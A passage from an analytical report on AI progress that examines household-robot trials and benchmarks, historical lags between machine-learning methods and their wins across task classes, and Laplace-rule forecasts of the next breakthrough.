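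The company's robot model π0.7, introduced in April 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a task is new. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own, then succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The developers found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in their own data, but they had also trained the model on a public dataset in which a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. They consider this quite different from the sweet potato task, but concede that with so much training data it is hard to be certain which tasks are new.

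T-shirt folding gave a clearer sign of transfer. A two-armed industrial robot succeeded 80% of the time, although the developers had collected no folding data for that robot. This matched the success rate of experienced human operators controlling it remotely and trying the task on it for the first time. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* cautions that there is no common method for checking such results, because each team sets its own conditions and success criteria.

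Other companies have begun to adapt these models to their own machines. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an unoccupied wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah, and a robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly after its makers spent four days improving the model. These examples suggest that one model can be a useful starting point for very different jobs. They don't show that it can do a new job without new data, because developers collect demonstrations, train the model, and use its failures to decide what to collect next.

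### The trials in 30 homes

The most informative results from unfamiliar homes in 2026 come from Figure, a California company. In September it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese account of the trials.

Figure's rules were strict for a company's own test. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company fixed the scoring in advance and gave no credit for partial success. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. A folded towel's corners had to meet within an inch. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. Figure used one version of the model for each task and did not adjust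 it between homes.

As a control, Figure also trained a second model with the same design and the same examples of the three chores, but without first training it on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. This model succeeded about 9% of the time. The evaluators scored both models without knowing which was which. The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

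The comparison is less useful for judging Index against other kinds of pretraining, because the weaker model started from random weights, while most vision-language-action models start from a network trained on web data. Figure's previous model also started from such a network, which makes it a fairer rival. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much task data, even though the older model had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

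Only the homes and objects were new. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, so the trials don't show whether it could do a fourth without more training. The margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points either way if every attempt were independent, but it is probably wider because the robot made an average of 14 attempts in each home. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results had not been independently peer reviewed.

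Factory trials have run longer, but in easier surroundings. According to BMW, as reported by Market Business News, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month trial in South Carolina, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. BMW was the customer, so its account is somewhat more independent than Figure's own. However, the robot repeated one job in a prepared area with extra safety barriers.

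### Independent tests

The widely repeated figure that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which describes them as real household tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K runs in a simulator, so the figure doesn't measure how robots perform in real homes. The AI Index contrasts it with a score of 89.4% on RLBench, which is also a simulation, so the gap between the two scores reflects how long and varied the tasks are more than the difference between simulation and reality.

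Academic groups have started to run shared tests on real robots. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven models in more than 600 paired trials, running two models on the same task and judging which did better. This method makes it hard for developers to prepare for particular tasks, but it only ranks models against each other, so the top model may still fail often.

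*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test on real robots that the robotics company Dexmal ran with Hugging Face. *RoboColosseum* (2026) extends this kind of testing to several sites, four types of robot and eight AI systems. It has separate tracks for models with and without extra training on the test's tasks. The track without extra training is closer to the situation of a robot entering an unfamiliar home.

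These tests improve on company videos, but none yet provides a single accepted score that the whole field tries to improve, as CASP and ImageNet did. Many developers still report results from simulation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), for example, gives success rates of 74.5% and 57.4% on two versions of RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark.

### Why progress has been slow

The most common explanation is a lack of data. Language models could learn from text that people had already put online, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that there is no comparable collection of robot movements. Xiaomi's model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement, a very large amount for robotics. Meta's Llama 3 language model trained on about 15 trillion word pieces, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute roughly 750 million hours to read. An hour of movement isn't equivalent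 to an hour of reading, but a gap of several thousand times is hard to dismiss.

Video of people may narrow the gap. Figure announced in *Project Go-Big* that it had partnered with a property owner that has more than 100,000 homes to collect video of people at home. By September 2026, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's commentary for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. At that rate it would gain about 50,000 hours a day. However, video doesn't record how hard a person grips or pushes, and human hands differ from robot hands. Figure's controlled comparison is the best evidence so far that such video helps anyway, and it supports the view that data has been a major obstacle.

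Physical trials are also slow. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost test on real robots, took more than 20 hours to run about 800 trials of seven models, which left time to try each variation of a task only once per model. One of the seven, an older and smaller network called ACT, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under altered ones.

When robot trials are slow, even measuring high reliability takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At 90 seconds each, that takes 75 hours for a single task, and any failure increases the number of trials needed.

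Contact creates a different kind of difficulty. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP in June 2026 that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and its contact with the cup, and that this is much more complex than predicting the next word. The force of the grip shows why. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

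N = mg / 2μ

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the friction between finger and object. A 300-gram cup needs about 3 newtons per finger if μ is 0.5, and more than 7 if the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2. A camera can't measure μ directly, and squeezing harder may crush a paper cup. Simulators have to guess such values, which is why OpenAI randomised them. Some researchers hope that world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions, will provide better practice.

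Most chores consist of many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a robot tidying a room handles each toy correctly with probability p, it clears n toys with probability pⁿ. A robot that handles 96% of toys correctly would clear a room of 14 about 56% of the time. To clear the room 99% of the time, it could mishandle only about one toy in 1,400. A robot that notices a dropped toy and tries again can do better than this, so learning to recover from mistakes may be as valuable as making fewer of them.

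Home users will probably expect something near the higher figure, since a robot that leaves half the beds unmade needs constant supervision. 1X plans to let owners of its NEO home robot, which it is selling in advance for $20,000, schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs. This may make the robot useful sooner, but a chore that a person completes by remote control doesn't show that the model can do it.

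### Driving, a narrower physical task

Self-driving taxis show that learned systems can reach regular service in the physical world. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened rides without a human driver to the public in 2020. Waymo (2023) reports that by early 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel and had two collisions serious enough for a police report. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September.

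Waymo needed that distance to show that its cars were safe. It estimates that human drivers on comparable roads have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or about one every five million miles, so it could learn almost nothing about such crashes from its first million miles. Over the full distance, Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer of them, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but other researchers can check the crash reports it used, which operators must file with the US road safety regulator.

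Driving is easier than housework in several ways. A car's program mainly has to steer, control speed and avoid touching things. Waymo also chooses where it operates, and all its cars have similar controls. Even so, the cars needed far more practice than people do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, contrasts more than 200 million miles on real roads with the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a learner. Driving is a narrow physical task, and a well-funded company took 11 years to bring it to public service, so a long wait for household robots is not surprising.

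### What would count as an opening, and the four dates

Picking up single objects probably already counts as an open class of tasks. By 2018, more than one laboratory had shown learned systems beating hand-designed ones at it. The field would need an accepted test before it could judge whether the broader class, handling varied objects in unfamiliar places, is open too.

In one reasonable test, an independent group would choose 20 common chores and 50 homes that no developer had seen. The class would count as open when a learned robot completed at least 95% of the 1,000 attempts without help, with a margin of error between one and two percentage points, and a second company's robot then did the same. The evaluators could also have a skilled person operate the same robot remotely. This would provide a fair baseline, because both would use the same hands, and show how many of the failures came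 from the hardware.

Helix 2.5 falls well short of that standard on reliability, and Figure tested it on only three chores. But its 56% success rate in strangers' homes is much better than two cubes out of ten. The pass mark is also a matter of judgement, and a forecaster who would accept 80% on a handful of chores should expect the opening to come considerably sooner.

| | Picking up single objects | Handling varied objects in unfamiliar places |
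|---|---|---|
| Core method published | 2015 to 2016 | 2023, provisionally |
| Data and computing power available | about 2016 | not clearly by late 2026 |
| First beat the incumbent | 2016 to 2018 | not by late 2026 |
| Became the standard tool | in some warehouses only | not by late 2026 |

The 2023 date comes from RT-2 and assumes that vision-language-action models will prove to be the method that works. Helix 2.5 already departs from RT-2's approach by learning from human video without starting from a language model, so historians may choose a different date. The wait so far is three years from RT-2, ten from Google's grasping robots, or fourteen from AlexNet, and each figure is a minimum.

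## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers have spent at least three years trying to get robots to handle varied objects in unfamiliar places, while competition mathematics opened within six months of the method that worked. The table lists these two and the other ten classes of tasks in the order in which learned methods won. The last three columns give the gaps in years, and "resources" means the data and computing power the method needed.

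| Class of tasks | Method published | Resources available | First win | Standard tool | Method to win | Resources to win | Win to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | about 1990 | about 2008 | 2011 | about 2012 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Objects in photographs | late 1980s | 2009 | 2012 | 2013 | about 23 | 3 | 1 |
| Atari games | 1992 | about 2013 | 2013 | about 2015 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
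| Translation | 2014 | about 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Go | 1992–2006 | about 2012 | 2015 | about 2018 | 9–23 | 3 | 3 |
| Picking up single objects | 2015–2016 | about 2016 | 2016–2018 | some warehouses only | 0–3 | 0–2 | 8 or more |
| Protein structure | 2015–2017 | about 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| General language tasks | 2017 | about 2017 | 2018 | about 2020 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weather up to ten days ahead | 2017–2021 | about 2018 | 2022 | 2025, beside physics | 1–5 | 4 | 3 |
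| Competition mathematics | 2022 | about 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | under 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Small tables of data | 2022 | about 2018 | 2025 | not yet | 2.5 | 7 | more than 1 |
| Varied objects, unfamiliar places | 2023, provisionally | not clearly yet | not yet | not yet | 3 or more | – | – |

For proteins, the three years run from the very deep convolutional network of 2015 to the first AlphaFold's win in 2018.

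### Which gaps have shortened

The time from method to win appears much shorter for later classes of tasks, mostly because of how the methods are dated. The first three classes, speech, images and Atari, took more than twenty years, counting from an old idea that researchers revived. Every later class except Go took five years or fewer, but for most of these the count starts at the last component researchers added.

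Progress appears to have sped up enormously, mostly because some cases are counted from their oldest ancestor and others from their newest ingredient. Counted from the oldest ancestor, translation and general language tasks took about 18 years, and proteins took nearly 30, because the first AlphaFold descended from the convolutional networks of the late 1980s. Counted from the newest ingredient, speech took five years. Images and Atari took almost no time, because both teams published their training recipes along with their results. A forecaster can use either rule if it is applied to every case.

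The gap between having enough resources to open a class and the first win has usually been short, with a median of two years across the eleven classes that opened. It shows no clear trend, and the longest gap, seven years for small tables, is also the most recent. However, people estimated in hindsight when the resources became sufficient, and someone who knows when a class opened will tend to choose a date shortly before. In 2018 nobody knew that a consumer graphics card was enough to open small tables.

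The time between a learned method's win and its adoption as a standard tool has grown from one year for speech and images to three for proteins, weather and mathematics. The dates measure somewhat different things, since entrants in an image contest can switch methods before the next round, whereas a weather centre has to keep issuing forecasts while it checks a new model against the old one. The slowdown is probably still real, because users have more to lose from a mistake as learned methods spread beyond machine learning research.

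### New data as the bottleneck

The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made a similar comparison in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* in 2016. He asked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm, years | Age of dataset, years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess win over Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
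| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on object classification, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that deliberately building good ones could speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

His averages are correct, but all six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, so the middle column mostly measures how long after the 1980s each advance came. That is why it rises from 10 years to more than 20. An advance in 2035 that used one of the same algorithms would show a gap of over forty years, even if data had become no more important.

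The gaps for data are also short partly because teams often collect or choose data for a particular attempt. Google, for example, gathered its translation text in the same year as its win. Winning systems also tend to run on recent chips, so by the same reasoning hardware could just as easily be the limiting factor.

Two of the six cases are doubtful. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 system as reaching human level on spontaneous speech, but in 2011 the best Gaussian systems still got more than 18% of the words in telephone conversations wrong. Deep Blue won mainly by searching ahead on chips designed for chess, so the lack of a dataset like its 700,000 grandmaster games is unlikely to have delayed the win.

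He also suggested that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass standardised exams or the Turing test might already exist, with only the right training data missing. Language models later did very well in exams, and they learned from text that was mostly available already. But they also needed the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone was using in 2016.

In 2025 the researcher Jack Morris took the argument further in a post reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four breakthroughs and pairs each with a source of data that researchers had not used on a large scale before:

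- deep networks, with the labelled photographs of ImageNet;
- transformers, with the text of the web;
- training on human feedback, with people's judgements of which answers are better;
- reasoning models, with "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

Morris argues that the underlying mechanisms all existed by the 1990s, and that some other design would have served the same purpose if AlexNet or the transformer had never appeared. As evidence, he cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of language network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits how much any network can learn from it.

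The choice of design can still matter, even though one alternative caught up after a year's work. Gundlach and colleagues also trained different designs on the same text, and their LSTM needed many times more computing than the transformer to reach the same accuracy. Even if both designs would eventually reach the same limit, one might need so much computing that nobody trains it that far.

Speech recognition is the clearest exception to Morris's rule. Deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures using the same recordings, and the field had long had large collections of recordings. His account fits small tables better, since TabPFN learned from artificial tables that nobody had used in this way before. But a program that generates tables is very different from a collection of photographs, and a verifier supplies no examples. If all of these count as sources of data, the rule is hard to contradict,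 because "unlocking" a source then includes inventing a way to use it.

Morris expects the next shift to come from video or robots, and notes that people upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Figure's trials in 30 homes give this some support. Its robots succeeded far more often after learning from videos of people, but still not often enough to open a new class of tasks.

### Hardware that favours some ideas

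A lack of computing power delayed the first few classes at least as much as a lack of data did. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until decades later.

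Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which pass data to and from memory through a single narrow channel. Multiplying large matrices, the main operation in a neural network, quickly overloads that channel. Specialised computers existed in the 1980s, but most, like the leading AI programming languages LISP and Prolog, suited programs based on logical rules.

Switching to graphics processors greatly reduced the hardware needed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

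The hardware lottery can't explain every long wait. Computers were powerful enough for small tables and competition mathematics years before anyone found the right method. Hooker's account better explains why one method beats another. The transformer beat recurrent networks partly because it keeps graphics processors busy, and an equally good design that left them idle would have been at a serious disadvantage.

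Engineers also adapt hardware to successful ideas. Dean recounts that the early successes of deep learning led them to design chips that suited it even better than graphics processors did. Hooker worries that this makes it more expensive to depart from those ideas later. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already have paying users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this concern to language models, warning that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing one word after another.

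Not everyone accepts the comparison with a lottery. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post written partly in reply to Hooker, attributes most of the differences between deep networks and brains to basic constraints of the hardware each runs on. If that is right, which methods succeed depends on hardware but not on luck, because any sensible designer would choose methods that fit the machine. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can easily say how a failed idea would have done on different chips.

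Her essay also makes a more modest argument, which fits the table well. A breakthrough needs several things to go right, and the lack of any one can stop it. She borrows the name "Anna Karenina principle" for this, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. In speech, images, Atari and Go, researchers had the core method and waited for resources. In the other classes that opened, the method came after the resources or at roughly the same time. Once both were in place, the win followed within about four years in every case. Data and hardware are therefore rival explanations only for a particular class at a particular time, and the next class could be missing something else.

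### Signs of a shift in research papers

*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) looked for signs of a shift in what researchers wrote at the time. A small language model read titles and abstracts and recorded what kind of method each paper used, whether it took the established method for granted, whether it challenged that method, and whether it reported limitations. The model had to support each judgement with a quotation from the abstract. The study then calculated the share of papers in each category every quarter and raised an alarm when a share stayed more than two standard deviations above its earlier average for two quarters in a row.

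They studied two shifts:

| | Language, 2013–2022 | Vision, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 39,116 | 35,265 |
| Share using the old method | recurrent networks, 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022 | hand-designed features, 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019 |
| Share using the new method | transformers, 0% to 47% | deep convolutional networks, 0% to about 79% |
| First alarm | early 2016 | early 2013 |
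| Timing | five quarters before the transformer paper | one quarter after AlexNet |

The percentages cover only papers on the relevant topic. They show that a whole field can change methods much more slowly than the teams in a contest. Nearly every ImageNet team had switched by 2014, but hand-designed features didn't disappear from vision papers until about the end of the decade.

The early alarm in language reflected the growing popularity of recurrent networks and gave no sign of a replacement. It went off because the share of papers that took recurrent networks for granted had risen from about 20% to about 60%. The shares of papers that challenged recurrent networks or reported their limitations never rose enough to trigger an alarm. In vision, the first alarm came from papers challenging the old method, but AlexNet had already won by then.

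Ustyuzhanin and colleagues emphasise a much longer lead, of about six years, over a standard citation-based index. Most of that lead arises because calculating the index requires five years of later citations. The method is still a good way to follow a shift in progress, and the language model's output matched human judgements on 88% of the relevant abstracts. But the team chose both shifts because it knew they had happened, so the study can't establish how often the method would raise a false alarm.

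Counts of papers are also weak evidence of whether learned methods are winning, and a field can adopt a method widely without a new class of tasks opening. *Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) found that deep learning spread rapidly into new areas of computer science, and *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) found exponential growth in its use across all the sciences. In health research, however, papers that used deep learning were less likely than others to combine knowledge from areas that researchers rarely connect. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that scientists were mostly using it to deepen existing lines of work.

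Adoption can also vary widely within one field. Liang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does AI Innovation Go*, sorted 6,839 papers on AI and music by purpose and method. They tracked three families of methods: transformers, large pretrained models, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into a finished piece step by step. For each use of AI in music, they counted the years from a method's first appearance in the field to its first appearance in that use, then averaged across the methods.

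| Use of AI in music | Average lag, years |
|---|---|
| Generating music | 0.33 |
| Searching and analysing music | 2.33 |
| Copyright, safety and governance | 3.33 |
| Education | 4.33 |
| Health and therapy | 5.00 |

The researchers suggest that new methods reach a task sooner when it has large datasets, a clear objective and an accepted test. This matches the cases of proteins and weather, where archives and tests existed long before the winning networks. The slower uses of AI in music often need evidence from patients or pupils, which takes years to gather.

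But part of the difference may come from the number of papers. The collection has 1,522 papers on generating music and only 114 on health, over about eleven years. If one paper in a hundred in each area used a new method, the first would typically appear after about nine months in generation and ten years in health. The figures also record when a method was first tried, which may be long before it outperforms existing methods.

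### Methods that opened nothing

Lists of famous advances leave out the methods that looked just as promising and led nowhere. In 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented a working version of the capsule network, which they hoped would overcome weaknesses of convolutional networks. An ordinary unit in a network outputs one number, but a capsule outputs several, which together indicate how likely it is that part of an object is present, and its position, size and angle. Each capsule sends its output mainly to the capsules in the next layer whose estimates agree with it. For example, the capsules for an eye and a mouth on the same face should both send their output to the capsule for that face.

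In early tests, capsule networks matched the best scores on MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition, with fewer parameters than a comparable convolutional network. They also recognized distorted digits better, and many research groups began to develop variants.

Capsule networks failed on larger images. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best variant by then identified 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, compared with about 90% for leading transformers and convolutional networks. Nobody had shown that the original design worked on ImageNet.

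Hooker suggests that the hardware lottery may have held back capsule networks. She draws on *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), in which Paul Barham and Michael Isard argue that engineers have tuned chips and software so closely to established methods that new ones are hard to explore. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors.

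Mitterreiter and colleagues found a more basic fault. They trained 121 versions and saw no sign that the networks were building objects out of parts, which was the purpose of the design. The connections between capsules in the middle layers hardly changed between pictures. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. Better chips probably wouldn't have fixed the design, though they would have let researchers discover the fault sooner.

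People at the time could not easily tell which new ideas would last. The Air Street Press blog post *who remembers capsule networks*, published by an investment firm, describes a 2017 online discussion of the transformer paper. Some readers expected the paper to be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks. The post also lists other ideas that faded, including neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network. It used a lot of computing power and often rediscovered existing designs or changed them only slightly.

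The famous cases look less typical in a broader sample that includes failures. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers instead of starting from known successes. About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. Most of these algorithms have nothing to do with machine learning, so 14% is not a success rate for AI breakthroughs.

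Leaving out unfinished cases also distorts the lags. A list of wins compiled in 2017 would have included speech, images, translation and Go, but not tables, where trees had outperformed networks for years. Statisticians call an unfinished wait "censored" because they know only its minimum length. The music study has the same problem. Its average of 5.00 years covers only the methods that health researchers adopted, so it excludes diffusion models, which no health paper had used. Household robots therefore belong in the record as an unfinished wait, which could become much longer.

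## Turning the record into a probability for the next ten years

The next breakthrough, like household robots, has yet to arrive. Several writers have used the length of the wait so far, or the gaps between earlier breakthroughs, to estimate when it will come.

### Three forecasts from past gaps

John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who wrote *The Plan*, made such an estimate in 2022. In about 2014 he had told a professor that deep learning looked like earlier waves of excitement about AI, which had faded before a new approach started the next wave ten or fifteen years later. Instead, the transformer arrived about five years after deep learning took off, while interest was still high. By 2022 another five years had passed, so simple extrapolation implied that the next shift was due.

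Wentworth decided that diffusion models, which were then producing impressive pictures, were not that shift, because they did not open whole new classes of applications as transformers had. His standard is stricter than the one used for the cases above, under which drawing a picture from a written description could well count as a separate class.

He also distrusted his extrapolation, because one short gap could be luck and he expected the next shift to be harder to find. He put the chance of human-level AI within about five years at 20–30%, partly because a shift might be imminent. If another year or two went by without one, he said, he would expect a much longer wait.

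How well this has held up depends on whether reasoning models count as a shift. If they do, the simple extrapolation was right, and the shift began with chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, five years after the transformer. Wentworth does not count them. At the end of 2024, after o1, his best guess was that the excitement about reasoning models was overblown and that AI able to improve itself was still about one transformer-sized shift away. If he is right, nine years have now passed without a shift, and the five-year pattern has failed. But he also thought that if the excitement was overblown, an AI winter (a collapse of interest and funding) was likely within a year or so. None had come by late 2026, which is some evidence against his view. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) gives no new date for the next shift.

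Tim Pearce, in *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, describes a slower pace of one era per decade. The quality of hand-designed features limited progress in the 2000s, and the supply of labelled examples limited it in the 2010s. In the 2020s, transformers no longer need labels, but predicting the next word isn't the same as being useful, so developers have to adjust the model afterwards. Both changes of era bypassed the old limit, although most researchers had been working to ease it. Pearce guesses that the next era will remove the separate adjustment stage.

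He warns that extrapolating from three data points is risky. The risk is even greater because three eras contain only two changes, and eras that someone has matched to decades will naturally come once a decade. Even if changes do average one every ten years, a decade could pass without one. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is arguing with people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He lists the landmark discoveries on the road to today's language models:

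- neural networks in the 1950s;
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with more than one layer, in 1967;
- modern deep learning in 2010;
- the transformer in 2017;
- training on human feedback, and chatbots, in 2022;
- chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

He then applies Lindy's law, the observation that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects nine more years before something equally revolutionary. Deep learning is sixteen, so he expects sixteen more before an advance of that size. He puts a 25% chance on the first arriving within three years, and a 25% chance on the second arriving within five. People who expect language models to reach AGI unaided think it will arrive in about the same time.

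### Laplace's rule and the problem of time

Lindy's law is a special case of a more general rule for estimating how often events happen. The general rule derives from Laplace's rule of succession. Under Laplace's rule, if an experiment has succeeded S times in N attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (S + 1)/(N + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there is little evidence.

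Breakthroughs don't come in attempts, however. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use earthquakes to illustrate the problem. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another ten years without one at 2/3 if a decade counts as one attempt, but at 11/21, or 52%, if each year does. The answer shouldn't depend on how the time is divided.

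They solve this by treating time as continuous. Suppose events arrive at random at an unknown average rate of λ per year. The calculation then has three steps.

1. Before looking at the data, give each possible rate a weight proportional to 1/λ. This is the only weighting that stays the same whether λ is measured per year, per month or per day.
2. Update on the record. The chance of seeing n events in T years is proportional to λⁿe^(−λT), so the weight on each rate becomes proportional to λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT).
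3. For any particular λ, the chance of no event in the next t years is e^(−λt). Average this over all the rates, using the new weights.

The average is a ratio of two standard integrals:

∫ λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT) dλ = (T/(T + t))ⁿ

The chance of at least one event in the next t years is therefore

1 − (T/(T + t))ⁿ

Forecasters often start the observation period at the earliest event they know of. The period would then begin with an event however rare events were, so that first event is not evidence about the rate, and the derivation leaves it out of n. Sevilla and Erdil apply this to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Three occurred from 2010 to 2015, so n is 2, and in 2022 the rule gave a 62% chance of another before 2030. Using 14 earthquakes since 1906 instead gave 56%.

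If nothing has happened since the starting event, n is 0 and the formula gives a zero chance that anything ever will. In that case they add an imaginary event, which makes n equal 1 and gives Lindy's law, under which the chance that the wait lasts another t years is T/(T + t). That chance is one half when t equals T and three quarters when t is a third of T, so the event has a 25% chance of arriving within a third of T. Setting T to 9 and 16 years gives Alexander's medians and, after rounding, his 25% estimates of three and five years.

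His medians imply a 53% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within ten years and a 38% chance of one as large as deep learning. The same formula gives a 15% chance of waiting more than fifty years for a successor to the transformer. Such long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so only the median is usable. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, states the law in terms of the average remaining lifetime, which is finite only if very long waits are somewhat rarer than in this formula.

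The rule is less reliable for things that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the original rule usually overestimates their chance, because it starts by giving them even odds on the first attempt. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises a study by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to lead. The study estimated when AGI would arrive from little more than the amount of past effort and the fact that nobody had succeeded. Applied in 2021, after 65 years of failure, the time-invariant rule would have given AGI a 19% chance of arriving by 2036. The study's best guess was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, because it gave lower odds to early success. New classes of tasks have opened several times, so this problem matters less for the question here than for any single class that is still closed.

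### How many breakthroughs to count

The table applies the rule to Alexander's list for the ten years from 2026. The last column adds the imaginary event in every case. Sevilla and Erdil ultimately recommend this for consistency, though they acknowledge that it makes the estimates aggressive.

| Events counted | T, years | Chance of at least one in ten years | With an imaginary event added |
|---|---|---|---|
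| 2010 and 2017, since 1967 | 59 | 27% | 37% |
| 2017 only, since 2010 | 16 | 38% | 62% |
| 2017, 2022 and 2024, since 2010 | 16 | 77% | 86% |

For earthquakes in Chile, changing the period from 12 years to more than a century moved the estimate by six percentage points. For AI breakthroughs, one writer's list gives anything from 27% to 77%, or 86% with the imaginary event included. Anyone counting breakthroughs has to decide how big one must be, because they have no standard measure like an earthquake's magnitude. For example, the two rows that start in 2010 cover the same sixteen years and differ only in whether human feedback and reasoning models count as breakthroughs.

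The rule also accounts for uncertainty about the true rate. If forecasters were sure that breakthroughs arrive at an average of exactly three per sixteen years, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 85%. The rule gives 77% because the last sixteen years may have had unusually many breakthroughs.

### From a breakthrough to a new class

A breakthrough may open no new class of tasks, or may open one only after the ten years are over. None of the three writers estimates the chance of a new class opening, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. They leave out the imaginary event.

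Let q be the share of breakthroughs that open at least one new class of tasks. Three of the four breakthroughs on Alexander's list since 2010 did so: deep learning opened speech and images, the transformer opened general language tasks, and chain-of-thought reasoning opened competition mathematics. The fourth, training on human feedback, made chatbots much more useful but opened none of the classes in the record. Breakthroughs come one at a time, so the original Laplace rule applies and gives q = (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3.

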